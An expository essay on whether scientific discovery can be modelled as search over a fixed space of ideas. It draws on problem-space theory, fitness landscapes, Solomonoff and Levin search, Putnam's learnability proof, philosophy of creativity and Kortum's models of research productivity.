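# Whether scientific progress can be modelled as search over a fixed space of ideas

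## What it means to describe discovery as search

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often model research as a search in which the possible ideas already exist in some space and researchers find them one by one. If this is right, a faster searcher should find the same ideas sooner, and a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including research) might find them very quickly. Critics answer that science creates new concepts and questions as it goes, so nobody can write the space down in advance, and the conclusion about speed does not follow so simply.

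Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter *Uncharted Territories*, claims that "intelligence is mostly a search problem", because most thoughts combine ideas that other people have already had. Later in the same essay, he concedes that the search space is undefined until someone notices that a problem exists. Whether the concession undoes the claim depends on what "search" and "space" mean, and both words have had fairly exact meanings since the early years of artificial intelligence.

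### The parts of a search

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote some of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. (Simon later defended the idea of a logic of discovery against the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that there was one.) In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell described a person working on a puzzle as moving through a "problem space". Each point in the space is a state of knowledge, meaning what the solver knows at that moment. The solver uses operators to move from one point to the next, and evaluations to judge which point looks promising and which operator to try there. They distinguished the problem space from the "task environment", which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. Two solvers can have very different problem spaces for the same task.

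In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon wrote that stating a problem means naming a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating possible solutions until one passes the test.

Choosing a cookie recipe illustrates the parts of a search. A cook has a plain dough and 20 optional ingredients, each of which can go in or stay out. The *search space* is the set of candidates that the procedure could in principle produce and test, here 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576 recipes. The *representation* is the vocabulary and rules for writing a candidate down, here a row of 20 yes-or-no entries. It determines which recipes the cook can express and which lie near each other. A *move* turns one candidate into another. If the only move is to add or drop one ingredient, every recipe has 20 neighbours and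 no recipe is more than 20 moves from any other. The *evaluator* is the means of judging how good a candidate is. The cook uses a panel of tasters, while a mathematician would use a proof checker and a chemist an experiment. The *stopping rule* determines when the search ends. The cook may stop at the first recipe above a certain score, when the money runs out, or when no neighbouring recipe tastes better.

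### What makes a million recipes easy or hard

If each tasting took a microsecond, a computer could try all the recipes in about a second, and nobody would need a theory to choose among them. At one batch a day, the full list would take about 2,870 years, so the cook has to choose what to bake. Testing every candidate is already impractical beyond a few thousand, so making the space larger than that matters little.

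Simon and Newell made this point with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is given as 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. They estimated that a blind search would take a month at five attempts a minute, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. These people start with the most constrained column. Since 5 + 5 ends in 0, T must be 0, with 1 to carry, and each digit found narrows the possibilities in the next column. A well-made combination lock, by contrast, is hard to open because a wrong number gives no hint about the right one.

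How long the cook must search depends on how much one batch reveals about the other recipes. Suppose that each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of pleasure, whatever else is in the dough, and that the tasters score without error. Then 21 batches, or three weeks of baking, are enough to find the best of a million recipes. The cook bakes the plain dough once, bakes it 20 more times with a different ingredient each time, and keeps every ingredient that raised the score.

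Now suppose that ingredients interact. The standard tool for studying this is the NK model, which *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) traces to work on genomes by Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger in the late 1980s. The model has N components, each either on or off. A candidate's score is the average of N contributions, one per component, and each contribution depends on the state of that component and of K others. The result is a *landscape*, a search space together with the value of every candidate in it. (*Local Optima Networks*, by Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), also includes in its formal definition which candidates are neighbours.) When K is zero, the landscape has one peak, and a cook who accepts every improvement will reach it. When K is at its maximum, the scores of neighbouring recipes are unrelated. A recipe is a local peak if it beats all 20 of its neighbours.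 The chance of that is 1 in 21, so the million recipes contain about 50,000 peaks. A cook who accepts only improvements will stop at one of them, probably a mediocre one.

The number of peaks rises quickly as each component interacts with more of the others. Ochoa and colleagues mapped every point of random landscapes with 18 components and found an average of 43 peaks when each component interacted with two others, about 1,670 when it interacted with eight, and 13,801 when it interacted with all the others. They also found that higher peaks tended to have larger catchments, so a climb from a random start leads to a good peak more often than the number of peaks would suggest. These landscapes are artificial, and how closely any field of science resembles one is an empirical question.

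How much cleverness speeds up a search depends on how much each result reveals about similar options. If trying one recipe tells a cook about similar recipes, a clever cook with one oven beats a dull cook with a thousand. At the other extreme, Newell and Simon concluded that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can show more intelligence than another in finding them, only better luck. More ovens still help in that case, in proportion to their number.

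### When someone adds to the list

Somebody now suggests cayenne pepper, which was not among the cook's original 20 ingredients. Adding it doubles the space of possible recipes and leaves the old recipes unchanged. Adding a choice of six baking temperatures multiplies the space by six and also changes what the earlier results mean, because each old score applies only to the temperature at which the recipe was baked. The cook could not have made either change by adding or dropping the original 20 ingredients, so neither is a move within the old space.

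*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for a better cookie recipe at Google. Across 144 experiments, an optimisation program called Vizier proposed recipes, people baked them, sometimes after a chef had edited them, and employees scored the cookies. Vizier fitted a statistical model to the scores to predict how good any untried recipe would be and how uncertain that prediction was, then proposed the recipe with the largest expected improvement. At first it could vary only the salt, sugar, vanilla and chocolate chips. When the team felt that it was close to the best recipe of that kind, it expected to gain more from another spice than from further refinement. The team, rather than Vizier, then added orange extract to the variables, followed by cayenne and later the baking temperature.

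The best-rated cookie in Pittsburgh contained orange extract and cayenne, and it had less sugar than the original range allowed, so it lay outside the space where the search began. It is harder to tell how much widening the space improved the cookies, because the team also changed the scoring and the control cookie between rounds and could not compare the rounds directly.

When the experiment moved to California, the landscape changed, although the space stayed roughly the same. Vizier's final model put the ideal cookie at 262 grams of sugar and a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne in Pittsburgh, and at 90 grams of sugar and almost no cayenne in California. The baking procedure and setting also differed, so taste may not fully explain the change, but a search for the best cookie has no answer unless it specifies who is tasting.

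A change of representation can also reduce the work. Simon and Newell described a tennis club that wants to run a knockout tournament for 109 entrants with as few matches as possible. Searching all possible draws is hopeless. But each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches. In the lecture they used a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off, and asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every layout would take almost forever. Thinking about colour makes it obvious that no layout works, because the missing corners are the same colour and each domino must cover one square of each colour.

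Newell and Simon suggested in 1976 that the person who thinks of colour is still searching, but in a space of representations rather than a space of solutions. Defenders of the search view continue to give this answer to most examples of conceptual novelty. Newell and Simon had not yet worked out how such a search would proceed. In the same passage they called the discovery of representations "largely unexplored territory", and five years earlier they had listed the origin of problem spaces as the new question that their theory raised.

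### Three senses of "fixed"

The claim that the space of ideas is fixed can mean at least three things, and the debate often runs them together.

One meaning is that a fixed language, one chosen in advance, can express every idea anyone will ever have. For example, there are more than 10 to the power 738 possible texts of 500 characters in a 30-character alphabet, and this finite list already includes recipes for cayenne cookies and for dishes that need equipment nobody has built. A language model's token space, the set of all sequences of word pieces up to a given length, is a similar list. The claim is weak and therefore easy to accept. Nearly all the texts are gibberish, and changing one letter of a good recipe usually just produces a misprint, so the list hardly helps a cook find good recipes.

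A much stronger claim is that the representation is fixed, so that the searcher can already express every idea in it. The cookie team's first list of variables plainly failed this test. In science the failure can be hard to notice, as *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows with simulated physical systems. When all the candidate equations leave out the same mechanism, they may agree with one another and all be wrong, so an experimenter who looks only for disagreement among them will not detect the error. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that if every hypothesis predicts the same observation under every feasible experiment, generating more hypotheses is unlikely to help, and recommends examining the representation or the measuring apparatus instead. Its remedies include adding a hidden variable, changing the scale of time or space, and revising the list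 of things assumed to exist.

Ma and colleagues built a program that does some of this. It proposes a structural change to the equations, such as a saturation effect or an outside force, and an experiment to test whether the change is needed. It revises the equations only after the data have ruled out the current class. On 400 systems held back from training, with at most 32 experiments each, it recovered the true mechanism in 89.5% of cases. In these tests, expanding the space only when the data required it worked better than starting with a large one. A rival program that had a large library of operators from the start recovered the mechanism in 77.0% of cases and fitted 422 candidate models per system, compared with 46 for Ma and colleagues' program.

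The program could change its representation, however, only through a fixed grammar of edits that the researchers had written beforehand. To test this limit, they tried 200 systems whose mechanism the grammar could not express. In 88% of these the program correctly reported that its library was insufficient, though it had no means of adding what was missing, and in 5.5% it endorsed a wrong model. Even this limited ability to change representation is unusual, because, as *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) observes, computational discovery usually stays within a fixed representation, whereas psychologists who study conceptual change stress that a good explanation may need new distinctions.

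The remaining claim, fixed values, is that the value of each idea stays the same as others are found. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, tested something close to it on 56,498 published recipes that use 381 ingredients. They treated the collection as a complete and predetermined recipe book, and defined the usefulness of an ingredient as the number of recipes that a kitchen gains by having it. In a kitchen with all 381 ingredients, cayenne adds 7,950 recipes and cocoa adds 4,801. In a kitchen with a third of them, cocoa is more useful, because about 1.8% of its recipes can still be made (roughly 86) and only 0.5% of the cayenne ones (roughly 40). Cayenne recipes call for 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes for 7.2, so a cayenne recipe is more likely to be missing something. A cook who always buys whatever is most useful now can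 at first make twice as many recipes as a cook who buys for the bigger kitchen, but later can make only half as many.

The value of an ingredient changed even though the recipe book did not. A defender of fixed values can reply that we should score whole kitchens rather than single ingredients, since every possible kitchen makes a definite number of recipes. That is correct, but it makes the problem harder, because there are 2 to the power 381 possible kitchens and the cook now has to plan a sequence of purchases rather than pick good ingredients one at a time. Fink and colleagues also counted recipes without assessing how good they were.

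Someone can consistently accept a fixed language while rejecting a fixed representation and fixed values. A cook may believe that every future recipe will fit on a page of English, but also that today's list of ingredients is missing something important and that the value of cayenne depends on what else is in the cupboard. A fixed language alone doesn't support the forecast that a fast machine will soon exhaust the ideas, because a list of all possible pages doesn't show how long it takes to find the good ones.

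### Existing, being reachable and being testable

We can ask three questions about any idea: whether it exists in the space, whether a particular searcher can find it with the time and resources available, and how much time and resources it would then take to test. An idea may exist in the space but be too hard for that searcher to find, and one that is easy to find may still be hard to test.

| Candidate | Does it exist in the space? | Can the cook reach it? | What does a test cost? |
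|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dough plus two listed ingredients | Yes | Yes, in two moves | One batch |
| The single best recipe when neighbours reveal nothing | Yes | Only by luck | One batch |
| A cayenne cookie, before cayenne is on the list | In the space of English recipes, yes; among the 20-ingredient recipes, no | Not until someone extends the list | One batch |
| A fruit cake that must mature for ten years | In the space of English recipes, yes | Yes, if the cook can write the recipe | Ten years |

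A cook who thinks a thousand times faster may get to the cayenne cookie much sooner. The fruit cake still takes ten years.

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) build a similar separation into a system that designs molecules, antibodies and training programs for neural networks. They point out that a design can belong to a mathematically defined space without being known, and that a design the system can reach may still lie where its predictions are meaningless. They reserve the word "discovery" for steps that widen what the search can express, reach or predict, so they count baking an untried mixture of listed ingredients as exploration. Their use of "discovery" is narrower than the ordinary one, since most people would say that a cook who found a superb mixture that way had discovered it.

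Yu and colleagues also limit the claim that discovery is search to problems that a researcher can set up as a sequence of candidates and outside tests. Their definition excludes kinds of discovery for which nobody can yet specify the space, the test or the goal, and they do not estimate how much of science that leaves out.

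## Arguments from logic and philosophy about whether the space can be fixed

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934) that logic can help scientists test a theory but has no bearing on how they think of one. He left the question of "how it happens that a new idea occurs to a man" to psychology (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*). Herbert Simon began his reply, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973), by remarking that Popper, despite his book's title, denies on page 31 that scientific discovery has a logic.

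Simon asked less of a logic of discovery than Popper had. Some procedures find patterns with much less work than others, and people can study which ones do, even though no procedure guarantees a good theory. Suppose two people look for the rule behind the letters A, B, M, C, D, M, E, F, M. One tries rules at random. The other checks which letters repeat and which follow each other in the alphabet, and finds the rule almost at once. The second method is better even if the next letter breaks the pattern. Simon could therefore compare methods of discovery without first solving the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting a past pattern to continue.

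Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, argued that discovery needs no theory of its own because it consists of the same steps as ordinary problem solving. They admitted that a person solving a puzzle knows what a solution would look like, whereas it is hard to say what Darwin was looking for, or how anyone just before Lavoisier would have stated the problem of combustion. They also distinguished strong methods, which exploit detailed knowledge of a field, from weak methods such as trial and error, which can be used in any field. Scientists who enter new territory have only weak methods, which are about as inefficient as random search when there is little knowledge to guide them. So on Simon's own account, the theory of search helps least with the largest changes in science, although he and his colleagues pointed out that weak methods had solved some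 problems that intelligent people find hard.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a computer cannot devise new concepts, because it can use only the concepts in its language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later programs produced results that led to refereed papers in astronomy, cancer research and ecology. These results hardly answer Hempel's objection, since a publishable result may contain no new concept.

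Simon and colleagues had a better answer in the concept of mass. When two blocks joined by a stretched spring are released, the ratio of their initial accelerations is the same however far the spring was stretched. Each pair of blocks therefore has its own constant, and a table for n blocks needs n squared of them. If we instead give each block its own number, its mass, we can work out all the ratios from n numbers. Nobody observes these masses directly, yet one of the BACON programs, which look for laws in tables of data, could introduce such a term by itself. But its programmers had already allowed for unobserved numbers attached to objects, so the program found the new concept within a representation that could already express it.

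### Every theory as a program

A general programming language can express far more than that, and it provides the best argument for a fixed space. Any theory that yields predictions by a definite procedure corresponds to a program. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so a single list of all such strings contains every theory of this kind, including those nobody has thought of yet. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff gave every program a prior probability, a weight set before any data come in, that halves with each extra bit of length. His method predicts by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of all the programs that fit the data so far.

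Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a strong form of the claim, that the computable probability rules include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". Sterkenburg (2026) replies in *Solomonoff Induction* that defenders of this claim must hold that nature is computable, a view that is hard to assess. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who saw no sign that nature is "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

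If nature is computable, Solomonoff's method needs surprisingly little evidence. Forecasts are usually scored so that a predictor loses one bit when it gave probability one half to what then happened, as when forecasting a fair coin toss. Sterkenburg proves that if a theory has a weight of 1 in 2^100, the weighted average will lose at most 100 bits more than that theory does, however long the data run on.

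Even a fixed space of programs can take too long to search. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose solutions are quick to check. It runs every program at once and gives each a share of the time that halves with each extra bit of length. A program of L bits that needs t steps will therefore finish after about 2 to the power L times t steps in total. Suppose that t is 1,000 and a computer performs 10 to the power 18 steps a second. The search completes a 20-bit program in about a nanosecond. A 120-bit program takes about 42 trillion years, because the 100 extra bits multiply the number of steps by about 10 to the power 30. A computer a million times as fast could complete programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

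The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any universal programming language can imitate any other, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any task, and theorists often ignore the difference. Sterkenburg points out that for a given body of data the difference can be arbitrarily large. This matters in practice because a new concept that makes the program scientists need 100 bits shorter saves Levin's search as much work as a computer about 10^30 times as fast would. So even if the list of all programs is fixed, the language a searcher uses largely determines which programs it can reach.

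### What "no free lunch" rules out

People who doubt that any general method of discovery exists sometimes appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They proved that in any finite search space, all search rules that never repeat a test do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of results to the options. Suppose a cook has three untried recipes, each either good or bad, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If the first recipe turns out to be good, four combinations remain. The second recipe is good in two of them, and so is the third, so the cook has learned nothing about which to bake next.

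Hardly any of the landscapes in that average resemble a real problem. If about a million recipes (2 to the power 20) can each be good or bad, there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 landscapes. Programs shorter than 1,000 bits can generate fewer than 2 to the power 1,000 of them, so almost none of the landscapes have a pattern that a short program could capture. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the theorem holds for a narrower class of landscapes only if shuffling the values among the candidates always produces another landscape in the class. The class of landscapes in which similar recipes usually taste similar fails that condition, because shuffling destroys the similarity.

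The theorem therefore does not limit how well a searcher can do in a world with regularities, but it does rule out a searcher that does well on average without assuming any. Sterkenburg argues similarly that every machine learning method that can run on a real computer favours some patterns over others, and that its designers should ask which kinds of data it suits. In science, many of these assumptions are built into the representation, so an advocate of search still has to explain where good representations come from.

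### A pattern that defeats any given learner

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no single program can learn every computable pattern, however long it takes. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

For any program that reads a series of zeros and ones and gives the probability that the next digit is 1, there is a series with a computable pattern that the program never learns. Each new digit in this series is the one to which the program, after reading the digits so far, gives the lower probability (either will do if the probabilities are equal). Since the forecasts come from a program, this procedure is also a program, so the series follows a computable pattern. Yet the forecaster never gives the correct digit a probability above one half.

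Laplace's rule of succession, a classic forecasting rule, can be defeated by a series built against it. The rule sets the probability that the next digit is 1 at (ones so far + 1) / (digits so far + 2). This starts at one half, and we can choose 0 as the first digit. The probability of a 1 then falls to one third, so we make the next digit 1. That returns the forecast to one half, and we can choose 0 again. The series runs 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never detects. Someone can add a check for alternating digits, but a different series defeats the improved program, and the same is true of every later improvement.

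Putnam's proof shows that no single computable learner can eventually master every computable pattern, even though the set of those patterns is fixed. The proof also applies to a community of scientists, if a computer could simulate it. However, the proof constructs each series to defeat one particular learner, and observations of nature need not contradict a particular scientist's predictions at every step. The proof does not estimate how often a good learner would fail in practice.

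Solomonoff's weighted average learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. The obstacle is that no program can separate the programs that produce forecasts for ever from those that get stuck. Solomonoff and Levin include the stuck ones in the average too. A computer can then approach the probability of any whole series from below, with estimates that never fall. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that this ratio cannot be approximated in the same way. If it could, one could compute forecasts for a run of ones until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, insert a 0, and start again. This would produce a computable series for which the average gives the wrong digit the higher probability infinitely often, contradicting the claim that it learns every computable pattern.

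A computer can approach this forecast in the limit, but nobody can tell how close it has come. A user who needs an answer has to stop the computation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two defences of the method conflict. The ideal forecasts depend on which universal language one picks, and proponents answer that this dependence fades as data accumulate. They also recommend computable approximations for practical use, but no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the ideal does, so they cannot consistently do both. Sterkenburg adds that every existing prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of language, so the advice to approximate it gives almost no guidance.

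### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often argue by elimination, accepting whichever of a handful of theories best explains the evidence. This method is reliable only if they have thought of the right theory. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about this problem. It collects cases in which scientists had not thought of the right theory, even though the evidence of the time supported it too.

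One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of inheritance. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Darwin supposed in the late 1860s that every cell sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material. Nobody can count the theories that remain unconceived today, but critics argue that science now employs far more people, who should overlook fewer of them. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants make scientists warier of unusual theories.

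The gap is a problem for anyone who assigns probabilities to theories. Suppose a scientist gives two known theories 45% each and reserves 10% for "some theory nobody has thought of". An experiment then gives a result that had a 1% chance under the first theory and 0.1% under the second. To update, the scientist also needs the chance of that result under the unknown theory. If it was 0.1%, the first theory's probability rises to 89%. If it was 50%, the first theory's probability falls to 8%. Nobody can say which figure is right, because an unstated theory makes no predictions. Solomonoff's prior would remove the problem by including every theory from the start, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

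In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility is discovered. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink in proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios among them do not change. If a scientist thinks one theory is twice as likely as its only rival, and then gives a new theory a probability of one quarter, the probabilities of the first two fall from two thirds and one third to one half and one quarter.

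Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson replied in 2021 that a new idea can change the old ratios. In one of their examples, someone wonders whether the film at the local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. It then occurs to her that the difficulty of the language also matters, and that the owner probably prefers simple language. She associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before. Karni and Vierø's rule works when the new idea only adds an item to the list, but it can fail when the idea changes the meaning of existing items, as baking temperature did for the old cookie scores.

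In later work, Karni and Vierø model a person who can expect something unknown to turn up, and can fear it or look forward to it. Their approach assigns a number to the unknown as a whole without describing what it contains. A scientist who has no complete list of possibilities at the start needs both refinements, which are unnecessary in a model that spreads probability over such a list.

### Exploring a space and changing it

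The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished discoveries within a space from changes to the space. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) summarises her three types of creativity: combinatorial creativity joins familiar concepts in new ways, exploratory creativity searches a given conceptual space, and transformational creativity alters or expands the space itself. One of Boden's examples of transformation is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Chemists had thought of such molecules as open chains, and no rearrangement of open chains gives a ring.

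Shahhosseini and colleagues conclude that current methods for generating research ideas with language models are mostly combinational or exploratory, in Boden's terms. They classified the methods largely by how the methods work, so their conclusion is closer to an expectation about the resulting ideas than to a measurement of them.

Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, formalised the defence of search in 2006. He starts from a universe that contains every possible concept. One set of rules picks out the concepts that belong to the current space, another governs how the creator moves from concept to concept, and a third scores the results. Transforming a space means changing the rules that define it or the rules for moving through it. But the possible sets of rules also form a space, so transformation is exploration one level up. In Kekulé's case, the lower-level search covers arrangements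 of carbon atoms in chains, and the higher-level search covers rules for which arrangements are allowed, including one that lets the two ends of a chain join.

Newell and Simon's space of representations was an early version of the same idea. Simon extended it to spaces of problems and instruments in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987). In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he added that the most important discoveries often have to wait until someone finds a representation such as differential equations, or an instrument such as the thermometer.

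Simon took an example of problem-finding from his own career. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught him that the next dollar should do as much good in one use as in the other, but he found that nobody decided this way or could have. This surprised him, and he spent fifty-two years on the question it raised, which was how people choose when they cannot calculate the best option. One problem had come out of work on another, though Simon admitted that this does not explain where the earlier problem came from. He also admitted that nobody had worked out what rules KEKADA, his program for simulating how scientists follow up surprising results, would need to make the same discovery.

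Wiggins's reply keeps the language fixed, since his universe contains every concept from the outset, but he assumes that universe rather than constructing it. The upper search is also far larger than the lower one. Any subset of the cook's million recipes could be the permitted space, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible spaces. The upper level may itself need new rules, which would require another level above it. A universal programming language ends this regress, because a program that rewrites the rules of a search is still a program, but the searcher again faces Levin's doubling search times.

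Most of the remaining difficulty shifts to evaluation. A cook can score a recipe by baking it. To score a way of describing recipes, the cook has to search for a while among the recipes it can describe and see how good they are, so testing it once means testing many recipes.

Early results can also mislead. Asimov Press gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists thought light needed. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and supposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein's special relativity did without it. At first both theories explained the known experiments about equally well, so an evaluator that scored only the fit to those experiments could not have chosen between them. Relativity prevailed later, through consequences such as the equivalence of mass and energy. An evaluator could have used a sign that is easier to check, such as how few assumptions each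 theory needs, and that would have favoured Einstein. Wiggins's formalism cannot show whether theories favoured by such signs usually prove more fruitful, which is a question about the history of science.

### What a screwdriver is for

Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who helped devise the NK model, came to think that nobody can write down the landscape for living things in advance. He uses the term *adjacent possible* for the set of things one step away from what exists now, which changes with each step. Urn models, in which drawing a new colour adds further colours to the urn, express this idea mathematically. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Kauffman argued in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012) that no complete list of the adjacent possible exists.

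Kauffman's favourite illustration is a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, scrape putty from a window, prop a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The list has no obvious end, and no rule generates the next use from the last. A use is a relation between a tool and a purpose in some situation, so every new object or purpose can bring new uses, as the paint tin did for the screwdriver.

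The parts of organisms behave in a similar way. The swim bladder, which fish use to control their depth, probably developed from the lungs of earlier fish, and once it existed a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman conclude that biologists cannot state the space of possibilities in advance, so they cannot define probabilities over it or deduce the course of evolution from laws. Teppo Felin, Kauffman, Roger Koppl and Longo extended the argument to economics in 2014. They objected to models, including Simon's, in which people with limited powers of calculation search a given landscape for opportunities. On their view, more calculating power would not solve the problem, because nobody can list the opportunities in advance.

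No theorem comparable to Putnam's supports the claim about the screwdriver. The list of all possible texts already includes descriptions of the screwdriver's uses, but nobody can mark in advance which entries describe something that works. In the same way, a machine can list all programs, but no machine can list exactly those that run forever.

Even so, people can sample a set that they cannot list. Anyone who writes short programs at random will produce some that run for ever, even if it may be hard to prove that a given one never stops. Similarly, a person or a language model can suggest an unfamiliar use for a screwdriver, and somebody can try it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine making discoveries, or making them quickly, but it undermines forecasts that depend on knowing the whole set, such as how many good ideas remain or what share of them a faster searcher would find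 by a certain year. Samplers also draw mostly on what they can already describe. For example, nobody listing uses for a screwdriver in 1700 would have mentioned opening paint tins.

A defender of the fixed space can answer that its points should be whole states of the world, including tools and purposes, so that each state has a definite set of uses. Yu and colleagues similarly define their design space as the hypotheses that may become expressible during the search. The definition is consistent, but, as the critics complained, nobody can write out such a space before the search has run.

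### Explanation, prediction and Maxwell's equations

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, holds that people create explanations rather than derive them from data. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he says knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, and prefers explanations that are hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's grief for her daughter, but another god with another grievance would have explained it just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the northern has winter.

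Deutsch also accepts Popper's argument that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since to predict a discovery in full is to make it. The argument is sound, but it is compatible with a fixed space of ideas. A beginner cannot predict a chess master's moves without playing as well as the master, but the rules of chess already determine which games are possible. Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, does not reject a fixed language either. He thinks a computer could run a program that creates explanations as people do, though he denies that better prediction alone would amount to such a program.

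In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), David Deutsch imagines an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. An engineer could describe a spaceship to it and learn whether the ship would explode, but would still have to design the ship. In search terms, the oracle evaluates candidates perfectly but cannot generate them. It would still be very useful to a search as long as failures reveal something about better designs, because a designer could learn from each predicted explosion. But it could not help with a design that nobody thinks of describing.

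Asimov Press published a related argument about current AI. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had separate laws for electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a single set of equations, which implied the existence of electromagnetic waves. Nobody had detected these waves, and they later made radio possible. According to the argument, a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them all perfectly but would never have found radio. Most machine learning reduces prediction error on data whose categories people have already chosen, so it stays within those people's concepts.

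History partly supports this. Maxwell's equations contain a term, the displacement current, whose effects were too small to notice in the laboratory measurements of his day, so a system that learned only to fit those measurements would have gained almost nothing by including it. The physician William Farr's cholera records, which Asimov Press also discusses, illustrate the same problem. Farr found that cholera deaths in London were more common at low elevations and blamed bad air that collected there, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Because he had organised his data around the air, a program that learned from them could have described the link with elevation more precisely and still missed the water.

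But a measurement also pointed towards the waves. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured the ratio between two units of electric charge. The ratio has the units of a speed, and Maxwell noticed that it was close to the speed of light. A searcher looking for one short theory of electricity, magnetism and light would have had a reason to follow this clue. Maxwell's theory is short in a suitable notation, and Oliver Heaviside wrote it as the familiar four equations in the 1880s. It also lies within Solomonoff's space, where a preference for short programs would favour it over a patchwork of separate laws.

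The argument therefore works best against a system that has fixed variables and measurements and is rewarded only for fitting them. It is weaker against one that can add variables and propose experiments, as Ma and colleagues' program does within its fixed grammar of edits. Such a system might have arrived at Maxwell's equations, but somebody would still have had to build a transmitter and a receiver to produce and detect the waves, as Heinrich Hertz did in the late 1880s.

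## Economic models that treat research as drawing or mapping ideas

Economists can model research without listing any ideas. In the simplest models, each attempt is a random draw, and the economist only has to assume how often a draw reaches a given value. These models still apply when a new concept appears, as long as it doesn't change those odds. The economist can use the odds to calculate how much progress would speed up with more or faster researchers. The result depends heavily on the odds of rare, very good draws.

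### Why a steady effort brings fewer and fewer advances

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled researchers as drawing production techniques from probability distributions. He wanted to explain why American inventors patented about as many inventions each year as they had decades earlier, even though firms employed many more scientists and engineers and productivity kept rising.

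The simplest version of the model is an earlier one, in Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994). In that version, an idea is a way of making one product at a certain quality. Researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and the quality of each idea is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. An idea is used only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product.

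The slowdown occurs because each new idea is less likely than the one before it to set a record by beating all earlier ideas. Among the first 50 ideas for a product, each is equally likely to be the best, so the 50th has a 1 in 50 chance of beating all the others. The expected number of records among the first I ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/I, which is close to ln I + 0.577. This number does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

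Suppose a team of constant size tries 100 techniques a year. It can expect about five records in the first year, about 0.1 in the tenth year, which covers tries 901 to 1,000, and about 0.01 in the hundredth. After the first few years, the expected number of records in year t is about 1/t. The researchers work as hard and as well as ever, but the best technique found so far becomes harder to beat. This rise in the effort needed per advance is known as the *fishing-out effect*. The team can keep finding records at a steady rate only if its total number of tries grows by a constant percentage each year, which is how Kortum explained flat patenting alongside a growing research workforce.

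Productivity had also grown at a steady percentage rate, so each record had to be, on average, the same percentage better than the one before. Kortum proved that only the Pareto distributions have this property. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x^β. When β is 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Kortum inferred the shape of the distribution from the history of growth because nobody can observe the quality of untried techniques.

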